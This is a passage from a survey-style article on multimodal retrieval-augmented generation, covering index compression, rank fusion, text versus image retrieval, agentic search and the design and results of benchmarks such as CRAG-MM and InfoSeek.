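OmniEVIE shrinks this in three steps. It shortens each vector to 64 numbers, then repeatedly merges the most similar vectors until at most 128 remain, and finally rounds each number to a single byte. The patches of an empty background merge early, while a single unusual table cell tends to keep a vector of its own. The stored record consists of

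- 128 vectors × 64 numbers × 1 byte = 8,192 bytes,
- the sign of each number, at one bit each = 1,024 bytes,
- one average vector of 64 numbers × 4 bytes = 256 bytes.

That makes 9,472 bytes per item, or 8.82 GiB per million.

| Index | Bytes per page | GiB per million pages |
|---|---|---|
| ColPali | 263,680 | 246 |
| OmniEVIE, 128 numbers per vector, no merging | 256,636 | 239 |
| OmniEVIE, compressed | 9,472 | 8.82 |
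| One embedding of 4,096 numbers, two bytes each | 8,192 | 7.63 |
| MIDR's text index | about 38,000 | about 35 |

Compression makes the index 27 times smaller and lowers nDCG on ViDoRe V3 from 63.55 to 62.96 out of 100. These scores are averages over eight fields and questions in six languages, so they aren't comparable with MIDR's 0.6219. A compressed page takes up hardly more space than one long embedding, and about a quarter of the space that MIDR's text index uses per page. The last comparison is only approximate, because Mahata and colleagues measured the memory of a working index, while the OmniEVIE figure counts only the record itself. Even so, storage is no longer a good general argument against late interaction.

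Simpler methods achieve part of the saving. According to *Beyond Patch Aggregation* (2025), practical systems pool the 1,024 vectors into about 341 and keep 97.8% of the original quality. Granite Embedding Vision R2 starts from about 600 vectors per page and also produces a single embedding in the same pass.

Searching with MaxSim also takes time. Comparing a question of 20 vectors with one ColPali page takes about 2.6 million multiplications. Wang, Wen and colleagues needed 12.8 seconds on one processor thread to compare one question with a million items by full MaxSim, even in compressed form. Their faster search first compares the average vectors and keeps 5,000 items, then compares the signs and keeps 1,000, and runs MaxSim only on those. It takes 54 milliseconds and retains 99.5% of the top ten results on documents. A question that contains an image has more vectors and takes about 156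 milliseconds.

### Combining ranked lists

Many systems run several searches and have to merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score has no upper limit, a cosine never exceeds 1, and a MaxSim score grows with the length of the question. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d), summed over the lists in which d appears

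The constant is often set to 60. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search visually rich documents, uses this value to merge keyword and embedding results. With it, an item ranked fairly high in both lists can outscore an item ranked very high in only one. For example, an item ranked third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.032, while an item ranked first in one list and fortieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026.

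Merging the lists this way is a problem for pictures that only one search can find. A photo without a caption or lettering appears in the visual list but not in the text list, so its merged score is at most 1/61. Any item that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores higher. If the photo is the gold evidence and the collection contains many captioned pictures of the same subject, merging can push a perfect visual match far down the results. A system can protect against this by reserving a few places for the top visual results.

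A system can also have a model reread the top results and reorder them. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model with seven billion parameters, to reorder the top five results as a group. The share of questions with the right article in first place rose from 64.4% to 65.9% on InfoSeek and from 62.6% to 66.4% on Encyclopedic-VQA. But when MM-Embed, another model, scored each result separately, the InfoSeek figure fell to 33.2%. Reordering can make the results worse, so a benchmark should record them before and after it.

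### Which route finds more

Mahata and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for the text route by comparing MIDR with ColQwen2.5, a late-interaction system that searches page images. ColQwen2.5 scored slightly higher on the five English fields, with 0.6300 against MIDR's 0.6219. MIDR won four of the seven fields when two with French pages and English questions were included, and it had about a ninth of the index memory and about half the delay per question.

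| Field | MIDR | ColQwen2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.7170 | 0.7623 | −0.0453 |
| Finance | 0.6261 | 0.6276 | −0.0015 |
| Human resources | 0.6043 | 0.6018 | +0.0025 |
| Industry | 0.5197 | 0.5200 | −0.0003 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 0.6424 | 0.6382 | +0.0042 |
| Energy (French pages) | 0.6192 | 0.5967 | +0.0225 |
| Physics (French pages) | 0.4704 | 0.4663 | +0.0041 |

Four wins out of seven is weak evidence, because five of the seven differences are small enough to come from a change of machine. Mahata and colleagues report that running the same system on a different machine changed a field's score by up to 0.0043. Of the other two fields, ColQwen2.5 clearly wins computer science, where formulas, diagrams and code layout matter, but that field has only two documents. MIDR clearly wins energy, where GPT-5.1 had already written English descriptions of the French pages,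 so English questions could match them.

MIDR's advantage in memory and speed also depends on the system it is compared with. Mahata and colleagues acknowledge that they used unoptimised MaxSim, and they compared MIDR with an index that had none of OmniEVIE's compression. A stronger visual system, ColEmbed-3B-v2, reached 0.6730 on the English fields but needed 11.07 MB per page.

Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They wrote 40 questions about one large company's earnings calls, each requiring both a transcript passage and a slide. For text-based retrieval, GPT-5 described each slide and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedded the descriptions. For image-based retrieval, Jina Embeddings v4 embedded the slides themselves.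 Image-based retrieval scored 0.6543 on nDCG@5, compared with 0.5448 for text-based retrieval.

The experiment used only forty questions about one company. The two routes also used different embedding models, for transcripts as well as slides, so some of the gain may come from a better text model. Lumer and colleagues argue from their earlier work that the choice of embedding model matters little for text, but this experiment doesn't test that. Recall at 5 was almost the same, 55.3% against 53.6%, so the visual route found about as much evidence and mostly ranked it higher.

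They also had GPT-5 compare the answers, and it preferred those from the visual route 61% of the time. In this comparison, the answering model received the actual slides on the visual route and only descriptions of them on the other. Whether the model receives images or descriptions is a separate choice from the search method. A system can find a page through its description and then give the model the original image. A benchmark that returns both forms of each item lets teams test the two choices separately.

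Other comparisons suggest that which kind of search works better depends on the material. *Unveil* (2026) reports that image search works better on pages where layout and graphics matter, but misses details on text-heavy pages that text search finds. On the scientific papers in *IRPAPERS*, the two were nearly equal. Text search ranked the right page first for 46% of questions and in the top 20 for 91%, compared with 43% and 93% for image search.

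A text embedding model using model-written image captions did best on the expert questions of *MRMR*, which include images. It scored 54.1, while the best multimodal model scored 48.1. The multimodal model scored 67.4 on questions about expert knowledge, where many of the stored documents include pictures, but 37.4 when it had to find the theorem behind a calculation. The theorem collection has about one image per thousand documents, so once a caption has described the user's diagram, the system is searching for text with text.

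Captions did far worse in Hu and colleagues' test, where they lost more than half of the correct articles. A caption can describe a diagram well enough to find a theorem, but it is much less useful for distinguishing one church or species of beetle from another. For documents, the choice between routes is close and depends on the pages. For identifying a particular object in a photo, the evidence favours comparing images directly.

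The two routes also fail on different questions. In Mahata and colleagues' English test, MIDR beat ColQwen2.5 by more than 0.1 on 351 questions and lost by more than 0.1 on 362. Picking the better system for each question would give an average of 0.7042, compared with 0.63 for the better of the two used alone. No real system can make that choice perfectly in advance, but the gap shows how much using both could help.

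A cleaner experiment would vary one thing at a time. *Evaluating Modern RAG* (2026) comes close, with four systems that search either text or page images and use either one embedding per item or many. If a benchmark published baselines arranged this way, readers could see whether a visual system won because it used images or because it used late interaction.

### Agents that search repeatedly

The methods described so far run a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It starts with the user's photo, the question and a list of tools. At each turn it writes an instruction, for example to crop a rectangle from the photo, search for pictures similar to the crop, or search for a phrase. A program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the agent's input. The cycle repeats until the agent answers or reaches a limit.

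In the Seoul shop, an agent might crop the photo to one dryer and search by image, which brings up both the Korean machine and its European twin. It could then search by text for how the two models differ, find that the rating plate distinguishes them, and crop the photo to the plate. If the plate is too blurred, it can request another photo or answer that it can't identify the model. A fixed system would have to choose one of the twins after the first search.

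An agent can also appear thorough while making a mistake. If it settles on the European twin early, it can collect several accurate pages that agree with each other but describe the wrong machine. Cropping the image may not help much, since even cropping by hand improved CRAG-MM's image search only slightly.

Each search also adds material for the model to read. On Encyclopedic-VQA, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL five articles instead of one. The chance that the right article was included rose from 66.4% to 80.8%, but the share of correct answers, as graded by GPT-4.1, fell by 2.1 points. They then had the model take the articles one at a time, judge whether each was relevant, draft an answer, check it against the article and move on to the next if the check failed. Correct answers rose from 41.8% to 45.7%, and on InfoSeek from 37.6% to 39.5%. The model didn't crop the photo or write new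 searches, so the gain came only from reading more selectively.

To measure what planning adds, a benchmark needs to have the agent and the simpler systems search the same index. VisDocAgentBench does this with 2,375 page images. Its agents write their own search phrases and its non-agent systems use the original questions, but both search the same stored page embeddings and OCR text. For questions with photos, the search tool must also accept an image as input, including one that the agent has just cropped. Otherwise, the agent has to describe the crop in words and search with text.

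### What the assistants' own tools can search

People who build on a commercial assistant often use its file search tool instead of writing their own. According to Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which lets programs use Google's models, File Search can index images with an embedding model called gemini-embedding-2 but doesn't support audio or video. The sample code in Google's *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal* uploads a picture file directly, so the picture doesn't have to be part of a document.

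It is less clear whether OpenAI's file search, which the company describes as semantic and keyword search over uploaded files, can read images in those files. In its documentation for an older interface, the Assistants API, OpenAI said it did not yet support parsing images within documents, including charts and tables. That interface was scheduled to shut down on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, so the limit may not apply to the current tool.

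Benchmark makers can use a small test to check whether a product finds images by their visual content. They upload a photo that has no legible text and a meaningless file name, hide it among other files, and ask a question that only this photo answers. If the assistant succeeds, they remove the photo and ask again, because the model may have known or guessed the answer. The same test works for a web search tool if the photo is on a public page with no description. The test is worth repeating at the end of the evaluation, since a company can change its search tool partway through.

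## What existing benchmarks test

Researchers can find only the mistakes that a benchmark lets their system make. If all the questions are typed, they can't learn whether the assistant can pick the right dryer out of a photo. They also can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a poor search or from a page that had changed when every system searches the live web.

The table compares thirteen benchmarks on five features. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues), *MRAMG-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *MKG-RAG-BENCH* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) each present a benchmark and include a similar comparison. Two more of the thirteen, MRAG-Bench and Visual-RAG, appear in *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of how to choose among retrieved pictures.

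| Benchmark | Image in the question | Images in the sources | Searchable collection supplied | Gold evidence marked | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encyclopedic questions about photos* | | | | | |
| InfoSeek | Yes | Yes | Wikipedia articles | The right article | No |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | Yes | Yes | Wikipedia articles | The right article | No |
| M4-RAG | Yes | No | Wikipedia articles | For food questions only | No |
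| *Pictures as sources* | | | | | |
| WebQA | No | Yes | Results fetched in advance | Yes | No |
| Visual-RAG | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MRAG-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MRAMG-Bench | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MKG-RAG-Bench | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Documents* | | | | | |
| ViDoRe V3 | No | Page scans | Yes | Yes | No |
| MMDocRAG | No | Page scans | Yes | Yes | No |
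| *Open web* | | | | | |
| OK-VQA | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dyn-VQA | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Assistants* | | | | | |
| CRAG-MM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In InfoSeek, Encyclopedic-VQA and CRAG-MM, stored pictures mainly help the system identify what the user's photo shows, and the answer then comes from text. In WebQA, Visual-RAG and MRAG-Bench, the answer is in the stored picture itself. A system can therefore do well on InfoSeek without being able to extract an answer from a retrieved picture.

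CRAG-MM is the only one of the thirteen benchmarks with conversations, but it does not label the evidence for each answer. If an assistant gets the fourth question of a conversation wrong, a researcher can't check directly whether the search failed or the model misread a relevant page.

Neither document benchmark has pictures in its questions. None of the thirteen benchmarks covers an ordinary request such as finding the page of a scanned manual that matches a photo of a boiler's error light. None combines a photo in the question with pictures in the answer either. MRAMG-Bench and MMDocRAG grade pictures in answers, but their questions contain only text. M4-RAG has photo questions in many languages, but its sources are all text.

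It is easiest to mark the evidence for each question when the questions are written from that evidence. Wang, Hoang and colleagues started from two existing networks of linked facts, one general and one medical, in which some entries are pictures. They hid one part of each fact and had GPT-5 write a question about the hidden part, so every question has a known source. *CrossModalQA* also builds its questions from such a network and keeps the supporting facts. But some of the questions sound like a database entry with a gap in it, such as "What is the relationship between penicillin and bacterial infection?"

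Retrieval can make answers worse when a collection is added to questions that someone else wrote. Wang, Hoang and colleagues paired the medical network with two well-known sets of questions about medical images, and the models answered worse with retrieval than without it. The network probably lacked many of the facts that the questions needed, and what it did supply was a distraction.

### Encyclopedic questions about photos

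InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, both from 2023, ask about photos whose subjects have Wikipedia articles. InfoSeek focuses on named things and on questions people might plausibly ask. Encyclopedic-VQA has 221,000 questions about particular species and landmarks, such as the stone pine (*Pinus pinea*), which a model may recognise only as a pine. Because the right article is known for each question, researchers can score the search on its own, as Hu and colleagues did when they compared photos with captions.

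The photos are easier than the ones people take in shops. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pictures of prominent, centred objects with little clutter. An experiment at Meta shows that this matters. In *PixSearch*, Kim, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model to decide whether to search with words, the whole photo or a cropped region, and compared it with a version that always searched with the whole photo.

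| Photos | Whole photo only | Free choice of search |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 24.6% | 24.9% |
| CRAG-MM, ordinary photos | 44.2% | 45.6% |
| CRAG-MM, smart-glasses photos | 26.5% | 32.4% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The free version could also search several times, but cropping explains most of its gain on smart-glasses photos, because a version that searched only with crops scored 32.6% there. A team that tested only on InfoSeek would have concluded that finding the object in the photo was not a problem.

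InfoSeek scores from different teams are also hard to compare. Hu and colleagues searched 50,000 articles and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers, while Kim and colleagues searched six million Wikipedia documents and required the answer to match the reference wording closely. Qwen2-VL's 39.5% in the first study and the 24.9% in the second are therefore weak evidence of which system is better.

### How Meta built CRAG-MM

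CRAG-MM, which Meta published in October 2025, comes closest to testing what a general assistant has to do. Of its 7,943 images, 6,248 come from smart glasses and the rest from public sources. For some of the glasses images, Wang and colleagues listed kinds of things a wearer might ask about, sampled popular, moderately popular and obscure examples of each, and sent people out to photograph them. For the others, people wore the glasses in their daily lives and photographed whatever they wanted to ask about.

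The five photo defects affect 1,207 images. Of these, 401 have the object partly outside the frame, 300 have poor light, 215 are blurred, 167 are tilted, and 124 have something blocking the view.

The 6,462 single questions fall into six types.

| What the question requires | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer off the image | 462 | The brand of a carton of milk |
| Looking up one fact | 2,614 | The price of a sofa on Amazon |
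| Following a chain of facts | 928 | Other films by the director of this one |
| Comparing | 977 | Whether a product in a shop is cheaper on Amazon |
| Gathering several facts | 772 | Which of these drinks have no added sugar |
| Reasoning from facts | 709 | Whether the dryer will work in Europe |

Wang and colleagues wrote some of the questions from templates. They took a type of fact from a database, such as a product's brand, turned it into a question and applied it to the objects in the photos. For the rest, annotators looked at a photo, wrote a question a wearer might ask and searched the web for the answer. Because the annotators had to record an answer, the benchmark probably has few questions for which "I don't know" is the ideal reply.

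The 1,956 conversations average 4.9 questions each. Llama 3.2 90B drafted each one from a simple opening question, then annotators removed or rewrote implausible turns and looked up the answers. About 38% of the conversations change subject partway, as real ones do. But conversations drafted by a model may leave out much of what real users do, such as pointing the camera at something else or insisting that the assistant is wrong.

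Systems can search 800,000 web pages and 68,000 images linked to about 26,000 named things. To gather the pages, Wang and colleagues searched Brave with the annotators' photo-free version of each question and some deliberately misleading queries. For a question about a Volkswagen Tiguan, a misleading query might name a Toyota RAV4. They kept up to 50 pages per question and pooled them all.

This method gives web search an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because someone has already run the best query for every question and saved the results. The web collection also has only about two irrelevant items for each relevant one, compared with twenty in the image collection. These design choices partly explain why web search finds the needed facts for 88.6% of questions, while image search finds the right object for 51.9%.

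Wang and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, the system answers single questions and can search only the images. In the second, it can also search the web pages, and in the third, it uses both searches in conversations. They kept two of the thirteen subject areas entirely for a private test set, to see whether systems could handle subjects they hadn't been tuned for. They divided the rest into a validation set, a public test set and more private test questions, and released the validation and public test sets.

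### Results on CRAG-MM

The table shows results for single questions, in percent. Truthfulness is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with "I don't know" counting as 0.

| System | Truthfulness | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plain pipeline with CRAG-MM's two searches* | | | | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 31.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.4 | 49.9 | 27.5 | 22.6 |
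| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | −8.6 | 35.3 | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| *Competition winner* | | | | |
| Tuned Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 19.7 | 29.3 | 9.6 | 61.2 |
| *Commercial assistants with their own web search* | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 32.2 | 62.7 | 30.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.8 | 45.7 | 48.5 | 5.8 |

GPT-5 gave 14 percentage points more right answers than the plain pipeline with GPT-5 Mini, but also 13 points more wrong ones. GPT-5 rarely declined to answer. Of the questions each system tried to answer, GPT-5 got 67% right and the GPT-5 Mini pipeline got 74%. The pipeline may have skipped the harder questions, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the smaller model is more knowledgeable. But a user who acts on every answer would get a wrong one nearly twice as often from GPT-5.

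The assistants did better in conversations, where the questions are simpler. GPT-5 answered 70.0% correctly and 26.1% wrongly. Wang and colleagues end a conversation after two failures in a row, assuming a real user would give up, and count the remaining questions as unanswered. GPT-5 reached that point in 26.9% of conversations and the plain GPT-5 Mini pipeline in 43.5%. On average, the best system successfully answered only 3.2 of the 4.9 questions per conversation. Truthfulness fell by up to 22 points on questions that depended on something said earlier.

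The commercial assistants scored up to 46 points lower on truthfulness when photos were poor. The best score was 20 in poor light and 24 with an obstruction. But the benchmark has only 124 obstructed photos, and the public test set, which Wang and colleagues used here, has at most about 37 of them. With so few, chance alone could move a score by about 30 points in either direction. The overall drop is believable, but the ranking of the defects is much less certain.

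The competition winner's scores varied little between defects, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that systems can become more robust. Another explanation is that the winner replied "I don't know" to 61% of questions, which kept its scores close to zero in every category.

Objects without any writing on them were much harder to identify, and truthfulness dropped by up to 37 points. Less popular things were also harder, both because models recognise them less often and because there is less written about them to find. The benchmark can't separate these two causes.

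The three groups in the table are not fully comparable. Wang and colleagues queried the commercial assistants in September 2025 with each company's search tool on, so those assistants searched the live web instead of the supplied collection. The plain pipelines ran smaller versions of the Gemini and GPT models, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini reflects both the model and the search. The competition winner's figures come from the private test set and everyone else's from the public one. The plain pipelines can be compared with each other because they used the same questions, collection and prompts.

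### The 2025 competition

The KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, used CRAG-MM in 2025. The challenge drew more than 900 participants and over 5,000 entries, according to AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2025 Winners Announcement* (2025). Teams could use only Llama models and had 30 seconds for each answer.

The winning system scored 28 points higher on truthfulness than the plain pipeline on the same base model, which Wang and colleagues present as early evidence of the benchmark's impact. But its share of right answers was six points lower, and all of the gain came from cutting wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.6%, mostly by answering "I don't know".

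*Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how BlackPearl, a team from the Chinese company Meituan, trained its model to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The team had the model answer the training questions and, wherever it was wrong, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". This raised the team's score on conversations from 7.0 to 13.2. Running several searches per question and reordering the results added about two points, and reducing the share of "I don't know" examples took the score to 17.6. On the image-search task, the model declined 89.7% of the questions and still came third on the automatic leaderboard.

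The organisers then had people check the top ten teams' answers, because the automatic grader had marked some right answers as wrong. The best human-checked scores were 12.8 with image search only, 23.3 with web search added and 36.8 in conversations. The db3 team, from Peking University and Huawei, came second in the first two tasks and first in the third, and won the grand prize for smart-glasses photos, according to Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*. ADM+S Centre's *Award-winning tech enhances information retrieval in wearable AI devices* (2025) reports that a team from the University of New South Wales came third in the image-search task.

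The published winning scores differ. For single questions with web search, db3 led the automatic leaderboard with 12.4, but another team won with 23.3 after the human check. Wang and colleagues give the winning team's score as 19.7.

db3's experiments are more informative about the task than the final ranking. When Xia and colleagues simply added the top few image-search results to the prompt, the answers got worse. They also asked GPT-4o to name the object in question, and it was right only about 40% of the time, against about 20% for Llama. Telling apart similar cars, plants and dishes was especially hard.

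They then estimated how many questions their system could answer with different ways of rewriting the question for web search. It could answer about 33% with the original wording, about 46% with GPT-4o's rewrites, and about 60% when GPT-4o could see the reference answer while rewriting. The reference answer usually contained the object's name, so the last gain of about 14 points came from knowing what was in the photo.

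### Which step fails

In 2026, Oh and colleagues added the labels that CRAG-MM lacked. They took 1,149 of the single questions about smart-glasses photos, drew a box around the object each question was about, and recorded the object's name and Wikipedia page. They also wrote a version of each question that named the object, so that it could be answered without the photo. They left out questions that need no outside knowledge and those whose answers change over time, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

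| What GPT-5 received | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Photo and question | 48.9 |
| The same, with web search | 56.7 |
| The same, with image search | 61.5 |
| The same, with both searches | 61.5 |
| Both searches, after automatic cropping | 62.2 |
| Both searches, after cropping by hand | 62.2 |
| Question naming the object, no photo or search | 59.6 |
| Question naming the object, with web search | 73.3 |

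Oh and colleagues propose cropping the photo before the image search and report that their full pipeline adds 13.3 points to GPT-5's score. Almost all of that gain comes from searching at all, with cropping accounting for only 0.7 points, and a perfect crop does no better than an automatic one. For the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL, automatic cropping added 0.3 points and hand cropping 1.7. Wang and colleagues also found that cropping by hand improved image search only slightly. Kim and colleagues saw a larger benefit, but with a much weaker model that they had trained to use crops.

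They also conclude that most errors come from finding and using knowledge rather than failing to recognise the object. Their main evidence is that giving GPT-5 the object's name, without search, fixed only 20.9% of its errors. That understates the value of the name, because a model without search can't use it to look anything up. With web search, the name fixed 38% of the errors, raising the score from 56.7% to 73.3%. The gain is close to the 14 points that db3 estimated with different models and methods. Recognition therefore looks like a larger part of the problem than it did in the test without search, though more than a quarter of GPT-5's answers were still wrong even with both the name and search.

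GPT-5 named about 60% of the objects correctly, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o in db3's tests. The two teams used different questions and different rules for accepting a name, but one would expect a newer model to do better. Models were noticeably better at naming popular objects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Image search worked almost equally well for popular and obscure objects, so it helps most with the obscure ones, which models are worse at naming from memory.

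Some of the questions are unclear even to a person. In a photo with three cars, "Is this sold in South America?" has no single answer unless someone knows where the wearer was looking, which the photo doesn't record. Oh and colleagues rewrote such questions to identify the object, as in "the grey car on the right". Models became much better at locating the object, but their final answers improved by only 1.8 points on average, so unclear questions explain few of the errors.

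GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so these scores probably understate what current assistants can do. Newer models may also have been trained on the public questions and answers, which would inflate their scores without making them better at looking things up.

### Other languages, and answers with pictures

CRAG-MM is entirely in English, whereas Anugraha and colleagues assembled more than 80,000 photo questions in 42 languages from two existing sets, one about everyday culture and one about food. They supplied 306,794 Wikipedia articles for the first and 223,468 for the second, gathered partly by searching for the correct answers, which makes the collection easier than a real one. The models, all open-weight with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. Turning the photo into a caption and searching with that gave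 worse results than not searching. Searching with the photo and question together helped small models, but the gain shrank to nothing as model size increased. Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer when given bad evidence, but also less likely to correct a wrong one when given good evidence. The language of the evidence had the largest effect. Replacing English evidence with the same text in the local language lowered accuracy by up to 32.4 points for languages with few written resources, while translating only the instructions lowered it by one or two points for well-resourced languages. Anugraha and colleagues translated this evidence themselves, and for the culture questions a model had written the evidence with the correct answer in view. The test therefore measures how well models read other languages, but not what a search in those languages would find.

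MRAMG-Bench tests whether a system can put pictures into its answers, for example in the steps of a recipe. Yu and colleagues collected 4,800 text questions over 4,346 documents with 14,190 images, taken from web pages, scientific papers, recipes and product manuals. They score whether the answer includes the right pictures, leaves out irrelevant ones, and puts them in a sensible place and order. For 132 questions, the answer should include no pictures. The search found 99% of the needed pictures in the web material but 72% in the manuals, which average 65 images each. Yu and colleagues also compared giving the model the images with giving it only captions and the surrounding text, with markers where the pictures belonged. On recipes and manuals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57.7 with the images and 69.0 without them. Part of this gap may come from limits on how many images a model can accept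 at once. But on the web material, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average even though it can't process images, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a system places pictures that the text already describes.

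## Choosing questions that need both the picture and the search

To avoid results like DeepSeek-V3's high score on MRAMG-Bench, benchmark makers need questions that a system can answer only by using both the picture and search. They can collect questions from real users, ask people to write them, or generate them from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts.

### Where questions come from

Real users supply realistic photos and wording, but no answers or gold evidence. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) uses questions that blind people asked aloud about their own photos. The median question has five words, and the most common one is "What is this?" Some recordings started late and captured only fragments such as "oven set to thanks?" *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) draws on 2,500 of these questions, of which 53 were discarded because they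 were incomplete or concerned the service itself.

Annotators can record the answer and its source as they write each question, but careful work is slow. For *VisBrowse-Bench*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) assigned two experts to each subject, had two experts review every question, and had two experts solve each one independently. This process produced 169 questions. Annotators also know which page holds the answer, so they tend to include more clues than a user would. The questions in *VisBrowse-Bench* average 47.7 words.

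With a knowledge graph, a program can generate thousands of questions by starting from the thing in the photo and following links, for example from a building to its architect and then to the architect's year of birth. The path supplies both the answer and the evidence. But many of the questions sound unnatural, as some in CrossModalQA do, or are about things nobody would want to know. For *ReasonVQA* (2025), twenty people each rated 50 questions generated this way for correct answers and natural wording.

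A benchmark can combine these sources, using real questions to decide which subjects, photos and phrasings to include, and annotators or a graph to produce questions with known evidence.

### What people ask about images

Published usage data are too coarse to set the proportions precisely. Google Lens, which lets people search with a photo, handled nearly 20 billion searches a month in October 2024, a fifth of them related to shopping (Rincon, 2024, *3 ways visual search helps you shop*). A later, undated page from Think with Google gives a figure above 25 billion and lists translation, shopping and identifying things as the main uses. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, reports that Google told advertisers one in six searches is multimodal. However, Google's own figure from May covered only AI Mode, its conversational search, in the United States.

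Outsiders can't see the questions people ask with images. Google now tells website owners how often their pages appear in searches from photos and screenshots, but it leaves out the search terms (Rijo, 2026, *Google Search Console gains Lens and Circle to Search data, without queries*). Google's published examples give some idea of what people ask. In *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026), someone photographs a landmark and adds "what inspired this design", which needs both the photo and a search.

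Uploading an image ranked first in OpenAI's November 2025 list of ChatGPT's most used features, ahead of searching the web, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* (2025). In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia accounts for 7.8% of messages, but that category combines making images with analysing and finding them. Neither the ranking nor the percentage measures how many people ask about a picture, or how many of their questions need a search.

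*VisionArena* (2024) contains 230,000 real conversations with models that accept images. Researchers grouped 50,000 of them by topic and found many people solving maths and code problems, identifying paintings and places, and reading tables and diagrams. Most of the questions required reading text in the image. On online forums, by contrast, people mostly wanted help with a problem. *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (2023) sorts forum questions by purpose and reports that 19% sought instructions, 18% evidence, 17% verification, 16% advice, and only 10% identification.

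Many of these questions are poor tests of multimodal RAG. A homework problem needs the picture but usually doesn't need a search. The image was necessary to answer only 65.7% of the forum questions, and the other images often just showed how the question had come up. A random sample of real questions would therefore include many that a system can answer without the picture, the search or both.

### The text shortcut

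A text shortcut is a way to answer a supposedly visual question from text or memory, without using the image. Researchers have worried about this for over a decade. The dataset in *VQA* (2015) has 13 answers per question, some from workers who had not seen the image.

In *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on five earlier benchmarks before building their own, VDR-Bench. They gave each model the photo and the question with no search, with an image search on the whole photo, with text search, and with both searches. They then replaced the photo with a caption written by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and tested with and without text search. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

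| Benchmark | Photo, no search | Photo, image search | Photo, text search | Photo, both searches | Caption, no search | Caption, text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5 Pro* | | | | | | |
| SimpleVQA | 69.7 | 75.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| LiveVQA | 60.3 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| FVQA | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 43.1 | 42.6 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 43.9 |
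| MMSearch | 39.8 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 28.1 | 33.3 |
| VDR-Bench | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| *Qwen3-VL-30B* | | | | | | |
| SimpleVQA | 56.3 | 67.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| LiveVQA | 42.7 | 48.3 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| FVQA | 34.7 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 29.6 | 35.1 | 37.5 | 46.6 | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| MMSearch | 18.7 | 36.3 | 40.9 | 66.7 | 15.8 | 38.0 |
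| VDR-Bench | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

Text search helped Gemini more than image search did on four of the five earlier benchmarks, and helped Qwen more on three. Zeng and colleagues conclude that clues in the questions often give the answers away. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the models could still see the photo while they searched for text. They may have recognised the object and typed its name, which is a valid use of the picture.

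The caption results are better evidence. Without search or the photo, Gemini correctly answered 28% to 54% of the questions in the earlier benchmarks. Tongyi-DeepResearch, a text-only model, reached 60.7% on LiveVQA with captions and text search, about the same as Gemini with the photo and no search. Even so, Gemini scored 9 to 36 points higher with the photo and both searches than with the caption and text search. The earlier benchmarks contain many shortcuts, but also many questions for which the picture matters.

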